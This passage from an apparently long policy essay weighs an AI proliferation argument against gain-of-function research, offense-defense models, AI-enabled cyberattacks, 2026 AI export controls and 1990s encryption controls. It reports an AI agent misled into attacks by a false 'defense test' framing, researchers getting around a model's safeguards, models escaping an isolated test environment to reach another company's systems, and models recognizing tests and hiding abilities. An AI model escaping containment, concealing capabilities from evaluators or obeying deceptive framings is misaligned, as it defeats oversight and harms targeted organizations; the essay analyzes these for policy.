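The forum discussion *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* considers a campaign to ban gain-of-function research as practice for AI bans. Campaigners might learn what works, or at least what doesn't, without making enemies in the AI industry or turning AI into a partisan issue. The author vaguely recalls that leading biosecurity specialists had easier ways to reduce the danger and weren't focused on a ban. Another participant argues that the difficulty of regulation doesn't decide much by itself, because the alternative might be harder or do more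 damage.

By late 2026 institutions had partly met the challenge Yudkowsky issued four years earlier. The world's largest public funder of biomedical research had an explicit prohibition, but it covers only American federal money and can only encourage other countries to stop. Researchers resumed the work after both earlier pauses, which fits the delay premise, and the Soviet weapons program shows that a government can continue in secret. NIH (2026) has also proposed replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines that grew out of Asilomar with a biosafety policy for all biohazards, so institutions can still revise their rules after 50 years.

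The timing of the prohibition is more worrying for AI, because it came only after a pandemic that many people blame on a laboratory. If the scale premise is true of AGI, nobody will be able to write rules after the first disaster. The campaign against mirror bacteria shows that funders can sometimes act earlier, though almost nobody wanted to continue that research.

Gain-of-function research is also harder to ban than AGI in one respect, because a small team can do it with equipment that many biology departments own. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect than the chip factories and large data centers behind a leading AI model. Failure to ban it would therefore be weaker evidence about AI than Yudkowsky suggests. A ban that worked on a few grant-funded laboratories also would not show that governments could stop the AI companies.

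### Accepting the warning without the force

In 2012, the proliferation argument's spread premise was plausible for this research, since more laboratories were taking up the work and each added some risk of an accident. The scale premise was weaker. A death toll of 1.4 billion, 20 percent of the world's population at the time, would have exceeded Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but most people would have survived to rebuild and prohibit the experiments.

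The order to stop everyone by force would still have been absurd. One of the two teams worked in Rotterdam, in an allied country, and both had American funding. Washington could stop them by ending their grants, as it did for some experiments two years later. Force would have been no better against a laboratory in China, since an attack could start a war between nuclear powers and might release the viruses it was meant to contain.

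Critics therefore choose a poor example when they list gain-of-function research among the technologies the argument would wrongly have stopped. Many people who reject force think somebody should have stopped these experiments, and they may be right. They can accept the argument's warning about spreading danger but reject its remedy, because the remedy also depends on the delay and power premises.

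The case against force is weaker at the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. A laboratory that caused 1.4 million expected deaths a year would be more dangerous than most wars, and if its government refused every request to close it, a limited attack might be defensible. But that figure combines the highest probability with the highest toll, and nobody has shown that any real laboratory comes close to it. Defenders of a forcible stop for AGI likewise need evidence that the danger is near the top of the range of estimates and that nothing short of force will reduce it.

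## Offense and defense

An escaped virus causes a pandemic only if quarantine, vaccines and other protection fail to contain it. According to the defense premise, protection will also fail against AGI once somebody can build a dangerous one. Leading British politicians believed in 1932 that no defense would work against bombers, but eight years later radar and fighter aircraft helped Britain defeat a German air campaign. Anyone who thinks that no defense against AGI will work therefore has to explain why attackers would keep their advantage.

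### Measuring the balance

The offense-defense balance is the cost of attacking successfully relative to the cost of preventing or absorbing the attack. For wars over territory, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an invader must spend $3 million to beat an army that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1 and defense has the advantage.

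Comparing costs alone can mislead, because an expensive attack may still be worthwhile. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, therefore subtracts each side's costs from its benefits and compares the results. Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's enrichment centrifuges. It probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. The attackers had to learn details such as how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in the centrifuges. Engineers rarely keep such knowledge on computers, so the attackers needed spies as well as hackers. But both sides cared so much about the nuclear program that the expense hardly mattered to either.

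Slayton concludes that we can assess the balance only for a specific operation between specific adversaries. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, which is about what we would expect if Slayton is right. Whether AI in general favors offense is therefore too broad a question. The concept also fits accidents badly, because nobody pays for an escaped virus or decides that spreading it costs too much. The relevant measures for accidents are how much containment costs and how long it takes.

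### Why more spending can help attackers first

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that a great deal can change when both sides double their spending, even though describing the balance as a ratio, such as 3 to 1, suggests that nothing would. One of its examples is zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders do not.

Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker works hard enough to find A of them and the defender hard enough to find D, each at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw is (N − D)/N, so the attacker can expect to have

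A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws, as long as neither side's effort exceeds what it takes to find all N. Take a program with ten flaws and two sides that work equally hard. If each finds one, they will seldom find the same one, and the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. After that, extra effort helps the defender. The attacker has 1.6 usable flaws when each side finds eight, and none when each finds all ten.

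The effort needed to attack follows the same curve. If the defender has found five of ten flaws, an attacker needs to find only two to expect one usable flaw, which takes 40 percent of the defender's effort. The attacker must find all ten if the defender has found nine.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where an attacker can go around half a wall but not a whole one. The pattern depends on the defender eventually being able to cover every route of attack. They doubt that a warship's missile defenses could do so, because interceptors sometimes miss and would interfere with one another. If half the interceptors miss, five missiles get through when ten are fired at ten interceptors, and 500 get through when 1,000 are fired at 1,000.

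Two of the model's assumptions are especially important for AI. The first is that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If they use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which helps the defender. The second is that nobody adds new flaws, but developers do so all the time as they write new code. Defenders can catch up only if they find flaws faster than developers create them.

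Even then, finding nearly all the flaws may not be enough. If a system has 1,000 flaws and the attacker and defender each find half of them independently, the attacker has about 250 that the defender missed. If each finds 990, the attacker still has about ten. That is a large improvement if each flaw can do only limited damage, but not if a single flaw is enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Four technologies compared

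The balance differs widely among earlier technologies. For cryptography, the attacker in this table is someone trying to read other people's messages.

| Technology | Cost of attack | Cost of defense | Time defenders need | Does the same tool serve both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High, because an attacker needs fissile material, a working bomb and a way to deliver it. | Higher still, because an attacker can add missiles and each one that gets through can destroy a city. | Decades to build a missile shield, while a missile can cross the world in about half an hour. | Mostly not, because a warhead can deter an attack but does little to block one. |
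| Engineered pathogens | Fairly low for a skilled team, because many biology departments own the equipment. | High, because governments have to protect whole populations. | About a year for a vaccine, judging by COVID-19, while an infection can spread worldwide in weeks. | Partly, because the same techniques help to make vaccines, but vaccines also need trials and factories. |
| Cryptography | Very high, because no existing computer can try every key of a good modern cipher. | Very low, because ordinary devices encrypt messages almost instantly. | Years to replace a cipher that turns out to be weak, because so many products use it. | Yes, because a cipher hides a criminal's messages as well as a bank's. |
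| Networked software | Low, because one flaw can open every computer that runs the program. | Moderate but endless, because developers keep adding flaws. | Days to months, because someone has to write each patch and every user has to install it. | Yes, because a tool that finds flaws helps attackers exploit them and developers fix them. |

Nuclear weapons come closest to satisfying the defense premise, since no country could block a large attack. Civilization has survived them so far partly because a government that launched such an attack could expect one in return. Deterrence can therefore replace defense, but only against an attacker who has something to lose and whom others can identify. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, warns that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter.

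The premise is plainly false for cryptography, and measures to weaken encryption, such as the American government's Clipper chip, would have hurt the defenders. Networked software is the most useful comparison for today's AI because language models are good at writing and analyzing code.

### AI in cyberattacks

By 2026 there was evidence from real attacks as well as tests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found growing evidence that malicious actors, including groups associated with governments, use AI in cyber operations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about thirty organizations by falsely presenting the work as a test of defenses. The agent did an estimated 80 to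 90 percent of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the agent's work because it invented results.

AI has also made cyberattacks cheap to attempt. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used a simulated attack on a company's network to test the best public models. It reported in March 2026 that within 18 months the models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 per attempt. In July, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot planned to let anyone download. They used a simulated network that would have taken a human expert about 20 hours to get through. Kimi K3 got through once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, got through six or seven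 times.

Woodward and Rogoyski pointed out that real campaigns had so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and missing patches. On that evidence, ordinary precautions still worked. Those precautions may not work for much longer, since AI systems can now find unknown flaws outside the laboratory too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment it thought was isolated. The models had found a new flaw and reached the production systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

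### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing to get the same abilities to defenders first. The project gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft early access to an unreleased model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The first results, in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), support both halves of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. Finding and fixing flaws at this rate might eventually let defenders cover nearly all of them.

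Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, and the maintainers had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The count of patches is probably too low, because many reports were recent and maintainers don't announce every patch. But in the model, defenders fix everything they find. If they find all ten flaws in the earlier example and fix only 14 percent, an attacker who also finds all ten can still use 8.6 of them on average. Companies repairing their own code moved faster, and used a public Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

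In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations. That month Anthropic also began offering one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and blocked cyber work that could help attackers as well as defenders. Claude Mythos 5 lifted some of those safeguards for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic kept both versions in November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) said that organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

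Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a third arrangement, which puts Mythos inside security products. A customer receives a suggested patch, for example, but cannot ask the model to write an attack. This weakens the usual objection that a dual-use tool must help both sides equally, since a company that controls access can sell only the defensive output.

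Such control can also hurt defenders. In June the US Commerce Department required a license before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 security leaders demanded a reversal, arguing that the ban took the models away from defenders while China's Zhipu AI filled the gap. By August Anthropic was again expanding access to Mythos 5.

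A company that lets anyone download its models cannot control access to them. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the safeguards in Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting attacks during the July tests. The developer of a downloadable model could instead leave material about cyberattacks out of its training, though general progress might still make the next model better at hacking. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object to making models useless at finding flaws, because defenders would lose a tool that determined attackers could train for themselves.

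### Biology is slower to defend

Public evidence on biological weapons consists mostly of tests and is harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. This does not show that a novice could succeed. Generous and colleagues saw early signs that AI might help small groups create pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. But as of November 2025 they did not think AI enabled such groups to threaten society's survival, and they cautioned that this might reflect only the current state of technology.

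An attacker needs more than advice from a model. In their Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan list the later steps, including buying materials, getting access to specialized equipment and learning practical skills that nobody has written down. Governments can make each of these steps harder, for instance by requiring synthetic DNA companies to screen their orders. These measures work equally well against attackers who don't use AI.

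If prevention fails, however, biological defense takes much longer than a software update. AI can speed up the design of a vaccine, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions. A defender's AI would therefore help less here than in cybersecurity, even if it were better than the attacker's.

### Resilience and adaptation buffers

Kapoor and Narayanan favor resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They call non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If someone steals a model's weights or discovers a cheaper way to train one, a society that has relied on restricting access has little else to protect it. Resilience spreads protection across software companies, hospitals, power grids and many other institutions, so one failure does less damage.

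Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence is the history of cybersecurity. Programs called fuzzers, which feed a piece of software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them for free, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because developers have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Still, during the transition, when computer worms were new, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience requires many agencies and companies to work together, which the American government does badly.

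In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner proposes using the time before a dangerous capability spreads to adapt to it. The cost of matching any given model falls quickly. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Permanent restriction would become increasingly invasive and would still fail. But the delay before others catch up gives society what Toner calls an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

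During that period, governments could help power and water companies improve their security, stockpile protective equipment, and pay for vaccines that work against many strains. Toner would lengthen the period with better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do and limited delays in releasing open models. Project Glasswing is a small version of this plan. If published models trail the best ones by only a few months, defenders have time to write many patches but not to develop and distribute a new vaccine, so biological defenses would have to be ready before anyone knew which pathogen to expect. Warnings may also come late. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, which can hide a dangerous ability.

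Defenders of the proliferation argument can reply that both policies assume people will survive the first attacks. This is a serious problem for the part of resilience that involves recovery and learning. The software industry learned to protect itself after teenagers released worms, but nobody could learn from an attack that killed everyone. The reply is weaker against preparation, because people can install a patch or stockpile masks before any attack. Preparation fails if it comes too late or addresses the wrong danger, which Toner accepts could happen. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic upheaval and AI systems that might escape control, Toner would not "particularly like our chances".

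### AI against AI

Toner doesn't extend the proposal to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the same defenses would still work, because a misaligned AI trying to shut down a power grid would have to get past the same security as a human hacker. But they acknowledge that some measures that increase resilience to human misuse, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

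Much then depends on whether well-behaved AI systems could hold off a dangerous one. The defenders' best models might be newer than the dangerous one, and Toner thinks a more advanced model could sometimes partly protect against a less advanced one. Defenders could also run many more copies, with help from governments and companies. A dangerous AI might have to complete several difficult steps unnoticed. If it faced five independent barriers, each with a 50 percent chance of stopping it, an attempt would have about a 3 percent chance of success.

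That advantage shrinks if the AI can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96 percent, unless the defenders learn from the early failures and shut the AI down. Barriers may also fail together if companies build their AI systems in similar ways, because the flaw that made one system dangerous may also be present in the systems meant to stop it. Even perfectly reliable defenders would need people to approve and carry out many of their plans, whereas an attacker can ignore the law.

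Nobody has tested this at the level of AGI. The closest evidence comes from ordinary cybersecurity, where AI helps both sides and defenders can usually rebuild a damaged system.

Defenders of the proliferation argument have to explain why the first safe AGI would be strong enough to stop every rival laboratory but too weak to protect the world from what those laboratories build. Both could be true because closing a laboratory before it builds an AGI could be much easier than containing the AGI afterward, just as guarding uranium is easier than finding a hidden bomb. But a developer with a long lead could also use its AGI to repair software, detect new diseases and warn other laboratories about flaws in their designs. To justify force, defenders of the argument have to show that these measures would not be enough.

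### What AGI would need

The defense premise does not require attackers to have the advantage everywhere. A single way of killing everyone would be enough if it met three conditions:

- Defenders need longer to prepare for it than it takes the capability to spread from the first developer to others.
- Partial protection is not enough, because even one successful attack or accident leaves too few people to recover.
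- The defenders' own AI cannot close the gap, either because it is no better than the dangerous AI or because protection depends on slow physical work.

Cyberattacks alone probably don't meet the second condition. They could kill many people by disabling hospitals and power grids, but survivors could repair or replace the computers. Biological attacks more plausibly meet it. If the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria are right, no known defense would reliably contain them, and an AGI that made them easy to create would make a distant danger urgent. General protection against unknown pathogens, such as clean air and good masks, might save enough people to change that conclusion. So might defenses that don't exist yet, such as the "active shields" once proposed against nanomachines, but nobody can count on having them in time.

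Even if AGI meets all three conditions at first, it may not continue to meet them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve suggests that attackers could have the advantage only until defenders cover most of the routes. The premise would then support keeping dangerous AGI from spreading until defenders catch up, which might take a few years. It would support stopping everyone else indefinitely only if AGI is more like missiles than software, so that defenders never catch up however much they spend.

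## Strong cryptography and the internet: when the feared tool protects

In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon and tried to keep it from spreading. It spread anyway, and today it protects bank transfers, medical records and most of the web. Encryption is therefore the best historical case against the defense premise.

### Why a cipher counted as a munition

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to agree on a secret key, which meant meeting or trusting a courier. Public-key encryption removes this step. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key that decrypts it. In RSA, the best-known system, the keys come from two prime numbers. If the primes are 3 and 11, the public key could be their product, 33, and the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender computes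 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power 7, the private exponent, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, the original number. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private exponent. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, and ordinary computers could not factor their product in any useful time.

Two American academics, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the idea in 1976. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had found it a few years earlier and kept it secret, but that did not stop outsiders from discovering it independently.

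Governments had used ciphers mainly for military and diplomatic messages, and American spies depended on reading those of other countries. US law therefore put encryption on the same list as rocket launchers. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that Americans could use any encryption at home but needed a State Department license to export it, or even to offer a free encryption program for download.

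In practice, companies could easily export only weak encryption, usually with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. Each extra bit doubles that number. A computer that tried a billion keys a second would get through every 40-bit key in 18 minutes, every 56-bit key in about 2.3 years, and every 128-bit key in roughly 10^22 years. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers.

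### How the controls came apart

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that gave strong public-key encryption to anyone with a personal computer. Other people posted it online, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann under arms export law for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, which Americans could legally send abroad. Volunteers in Europe later scanned in the printed code of a newer version.

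Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he would need an arms license. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech protected by the Constitution, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed and held that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. The full appeals court set that decision aside to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first, so the case never produced a final answer.

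Thirteen of the 16 members of the National Research Council committee that reported to Congress on encryption had security clearances, and they concluded that nobody needed classified material to understand the main issues, although officials often said the public could not judge the matter without it. The committee's report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), found that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages and that its spread was inevitable in the long run. But it recommended relaxing export controls step by step, starting with 56-bit products, because the remaining controls would "buy time" for intelligence agencies to adapt. This is much like the adaptation buffer that Toner proposes for AI, except that here it was the government that had to adapt.

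At the end of 1996 President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for investigators to recover the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. The government soon dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time review.

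### The Clipper chip

The government also tried to make strong encryption that it alone could bypass. In 1992 AT&T announced a device for encrypting ordinary telephone calls. Officials feared that criminals would use it to evade wiretaps, so the National Security Agency hurriedly designed a substitute, the Clipper chip, and persuaded AT&T to switch. The government announced the chip in 1993.

The chip relied on key escrow, in which a trusted party keeps a copy of the key. Every chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy, with neither half usable alone. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key for that call. Each chip then sent a short block of data containing its serial number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted with its permanent key. An investigator with a court order would record the call, read the serial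 number and ask both agencies for their halves. The combined halves would decrypt the temporary key, which would then decrypt the call.

A telephone would not decrypt a call until it had received a block that looked valid. Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's own laboratories, showed in 1994 that the validity test was so weak that a user could produce a fake block that the other telephone accepted but investigators could not use. The user could then have strong encryption without giving the government access.

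NIST, the government's standards institute, replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It pointed out that the flaw did not expose anyone's conversations, that exploiting it could delay a call by 28 minutes, and that people who wanted to avoid a wiretap would probably just use a different device. This last point was true, and it was also the best argument against Clipper. Even if engineers had strengthened the test, criminals would still have had no reason to buy a telephone that the government could tap.

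The FBI apparently saw this problem too. *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, by EPIC, a privacy group that obtained the bureau's documents, reports that the FBI believed such encryption would have to be compulsory. The National Research Council's committee opposed banning other kinds of encryption, partly because there were so many ways to get around a ban. Only AT&T ever made a full product with the escrow system, and the government eventually abandoned Clipper.

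### What the FBI predicted and what happened

FBI director Louis Freeh told Congress in 1995 that law enforcement would be "unable to recover" if it lost the ability to wiretap (EPIC, *Excerpts from Congressional Testimony of FBI Director Louis Freeh*). In *Encryption Statement of Louis J. Freeh* (1997), he warned that encryption without access for investigators would "devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". One of his examples was a terrorist plotting to blow up 11 American airliners, who had kept encrypted files about the plot on his laptop. But the problem was still small, as encryption had frustrated five of the FBI's court-approved interceptions in 1995 and 12 in 1996. The Register (2000) reported Freeh's count of 53 cases in 1999 in which the bureau's technicians could not decrypt files.

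American courts publish yearly figures on wiretaps in criminal investigations, including how often investigators met encryption and how often they failed to break it.

| Period | Wiretaps authorized | Met encryption | Could not decrypt | Share of all wiretaps they could not decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2014 | 32,539 | 147 | 15 | 0.05% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2024 | about 2,280 | 608 | 533 | about 23% |
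| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

The first row comes from the Mercatus Center's *Going Dark?* (2016), which concluded that encryption was an insignificant obstacle to most investigations. The encryption counts for 2015 are from Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016). Freeh's warning would have looked like a false alarm at that point, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* makes it look early. Prosecutors sent no data on 329 of the 2025 wiretaps, and excluding those raises the encryption share to about 35 percent. The 2024 counts also come from the Administrative Office, and that year's total is estimated from the 24 percent fall in 2025.

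These figures could understate the problem. They leave out intelligence wiretaps and locked telephones. Investigators may also not request a wiretap on a service they know they can't read, which might be one reason the yearly total has fallen 58 percent since 2015. On the other hand, a wiretap that picks up encrypted messages may still pick up other useful calls, and the figures do not show how many investigations failed because of encryption. The reporting is also uneven. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder quotes a 2021 study by the courts' research center, which found that every county prosecutor might interpret the form differently.

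Freeh was right that encryption would block many wiretaps, though it took about 20 years longer than he feared. So far, he has been wrong about the consequences, which do not look devastating. Wiretaps led to 5,633 arrests in 2025, slightly more than the year before, and the rate of violent crime in the United States is about half what it was in the early 1990s. Crime might have fallen further if investigators could have read everything.

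### What the controls cost

The export rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, where strong encryption was legal. The National Research Council's committee found that the rules had made products with strong encryption harder to get there. Blaze adds that the dispute preoccupied cryptographers while engineers were designing the foundations of the web, and the results have affected users ever since.

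The export controls were still weakening web security 15 years after the government gave them up. Web software of the 1990s included deliberately weak "export" settings so that American servers could communicate with browsers abroad, and these settings remained on many servers. In May 2015 computer scientists in France and the United States published Logjam, an attack in which someone between a browser and a server could make both use 512-bit export keys. Public-key methods need much longer keys than ordinary ciphers, so 512-bit keys were weak enough to break. About 8 percent of the most popular secure websites were vulnerable.

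Nobody has counted how much criminals stole because of weak encryption. The benefits of the controls are just as hard to measure, since intelligence agencies do not say what they learned from foreign messages that stronger ciphers would have hidden. The controls may have helped those agencies for a few years. But when officials compared the risks, they focused on how encryption would help criminals and gave too little weight to how it would help everyone else.

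### The early internet

The internet also gave attackers new opportunities before defenders were ready. On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers through flaws in common software. He seems to have meant it to spread quietly, but it infected the same machines so many times that they became extremely slow. By a rough estimate, it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then online. Within days, programmers at several universities worked out how to stop it. By the end of the month, the Defense Department had set up a team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to future attacks.

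After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount in their Knight Institute essay. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

No well-known warning about the early internet was a serious forecast of human extinction. One of the gravest was of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", and the real attack on Pearl Harbor killed about 2,400 Americans.

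### Testing the premises

An American official who applied the proliferation argument to encryption in 1993 would have concluded that the country should forcibly close foreign software companies and mathematics departments. The spread premise was true, as PGP had already shown. The delay premise was also true, because the controls slowed the adoption of strong encryption but didn't prevent it. The power premise was false, because no government could have stopped people everywhere from writing short programs.

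The defense premise was false for encryption, which is itself a protective measure, and stopping its spread would have left more people exposed to theft and espionage. Restricting AI carries a similar risk, because a rule that keeps a model from attackers can also keep it from defenders. But the encryption case doesn't show that the premise is false of AGI, because a cipher can only hide and authenticate information, not design a pathogen or pursue aims of its own.

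The scale premise was never credible for encryption. Freeh, who had every reason to stress the danger, spoke of unsolved crimes and terrorist attacks that the FBI might fail to prevent. Such attacks could kill thousands of people, but it was clear even then that a country could recover from them and change its laws afterward. Encryption and the internet are therefore the weakest parallels to AGI on the critics' list. Someone can consistently accept every premise about AGI and still reject force against cryptographers.

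### Containing what anyone can copy

Defenders of the proliferation argument can use part of this history as evidence. The United States had the best cryptographers, strict laws and a strong motive, and it still could not contain a program that fits in a book. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the usual lesson is that export controls work badly on software, and they think downloadable AI models raise the same problem. If they are right, the failure of the controls supports the spread premise. That failure did little harm in the 1990s because the software that spread was mostly protective.

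AI should be easier to contain than PGP was. Once Diffie and Hellman had published their idea, a competent programmer could write encryption software on an ordinary computer. An AI company can keep its model's weights secret, and anyone who steals them still needs many chips to run the model. That may change once a comparable model is available for download.

### The order of June 2026

The US government tested this in June 2026 with an order that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released on June 9. It was the first time the government had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and applied even to the company's foreign employees. By that night nobody could use either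 model. Officials could not have shut off PGP this way, because copies were already on computers all over the world by the time prosecutors began investigating.

The letter has not been published. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, it most likely rested on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license. The department had often used this power to stop chip shipments to particular customers in China, but never so broadly. S&P Global (2026) reports that other agencies did not review the order, and that the official in charge of export controls said they did not have to. By Kapoor and Narayanan's standards, the order was an extraordinary intervention.

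Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what led to the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Tech Policy Press mentions a different explanation, from a single source, that officials feared a group with links to China had gained access to Mythos. If Anthropic is right, the order did little to prevent what had alarmed the government, even though it stopped everyone from using Fable.

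Competitors responded within a day. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run, and advertised it as access without borders. Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, but the order gave foreign customers a reason to want it. CEPA, a Washington think tank, also sees customers in Europe and Asia looking for suppliers that cannot suddenly cut them off.

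Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Russia, China and even Europe, an ally, spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Controls that cut off friendly countries can therefore speed up the spread they are supposed to prevent. But building a leading AI model costs far more each year, so most countries will have to rely on models that others publish.

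The order lasted 18 days. On June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models so that officials could test them before release.

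Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, drew the comparison with the 1990s as soon as the order became public. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as saying that earlier attempts to restrict software exports had generally failed. He also blamed Anthropic, arguing that if a company keeps advertising its product as a weapon, it should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic did initially withhold Mythos from general release because it considered the model too dangerous, so the government's fear had some basis even if its evidence was weak.

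Encryption controls loosened over time, but AI controls have so far spread from one company toward the whole industry. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. In August the government reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary only in name. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted this kind of escalation before the June order.

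Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued in April that people will get around any single point of control over AI. The June order only partly fits that view. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have obtained the weights of either model, so the government could still decide who used them. It had no such power over models that Chinese companies had already published. To contain a dangerous AGI, a government would therefore have to act before anyone released or stole the weights and before a foreign laboratory built something as capable, which would be harder than controlling its own companies.

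## Molecular nanotechnology: the same argument made once before

Between 1986 and 2002, several writers, including Yudkowsky, made nearly the whole proliferation argument about molecular nanotechnology, which would use molecule-sized machines to build things atom by atom. Unlike encryption, which spread and did little of the harm that officials had feared, molecular nanotechnology never arrived.

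### Assemblers and grey goo

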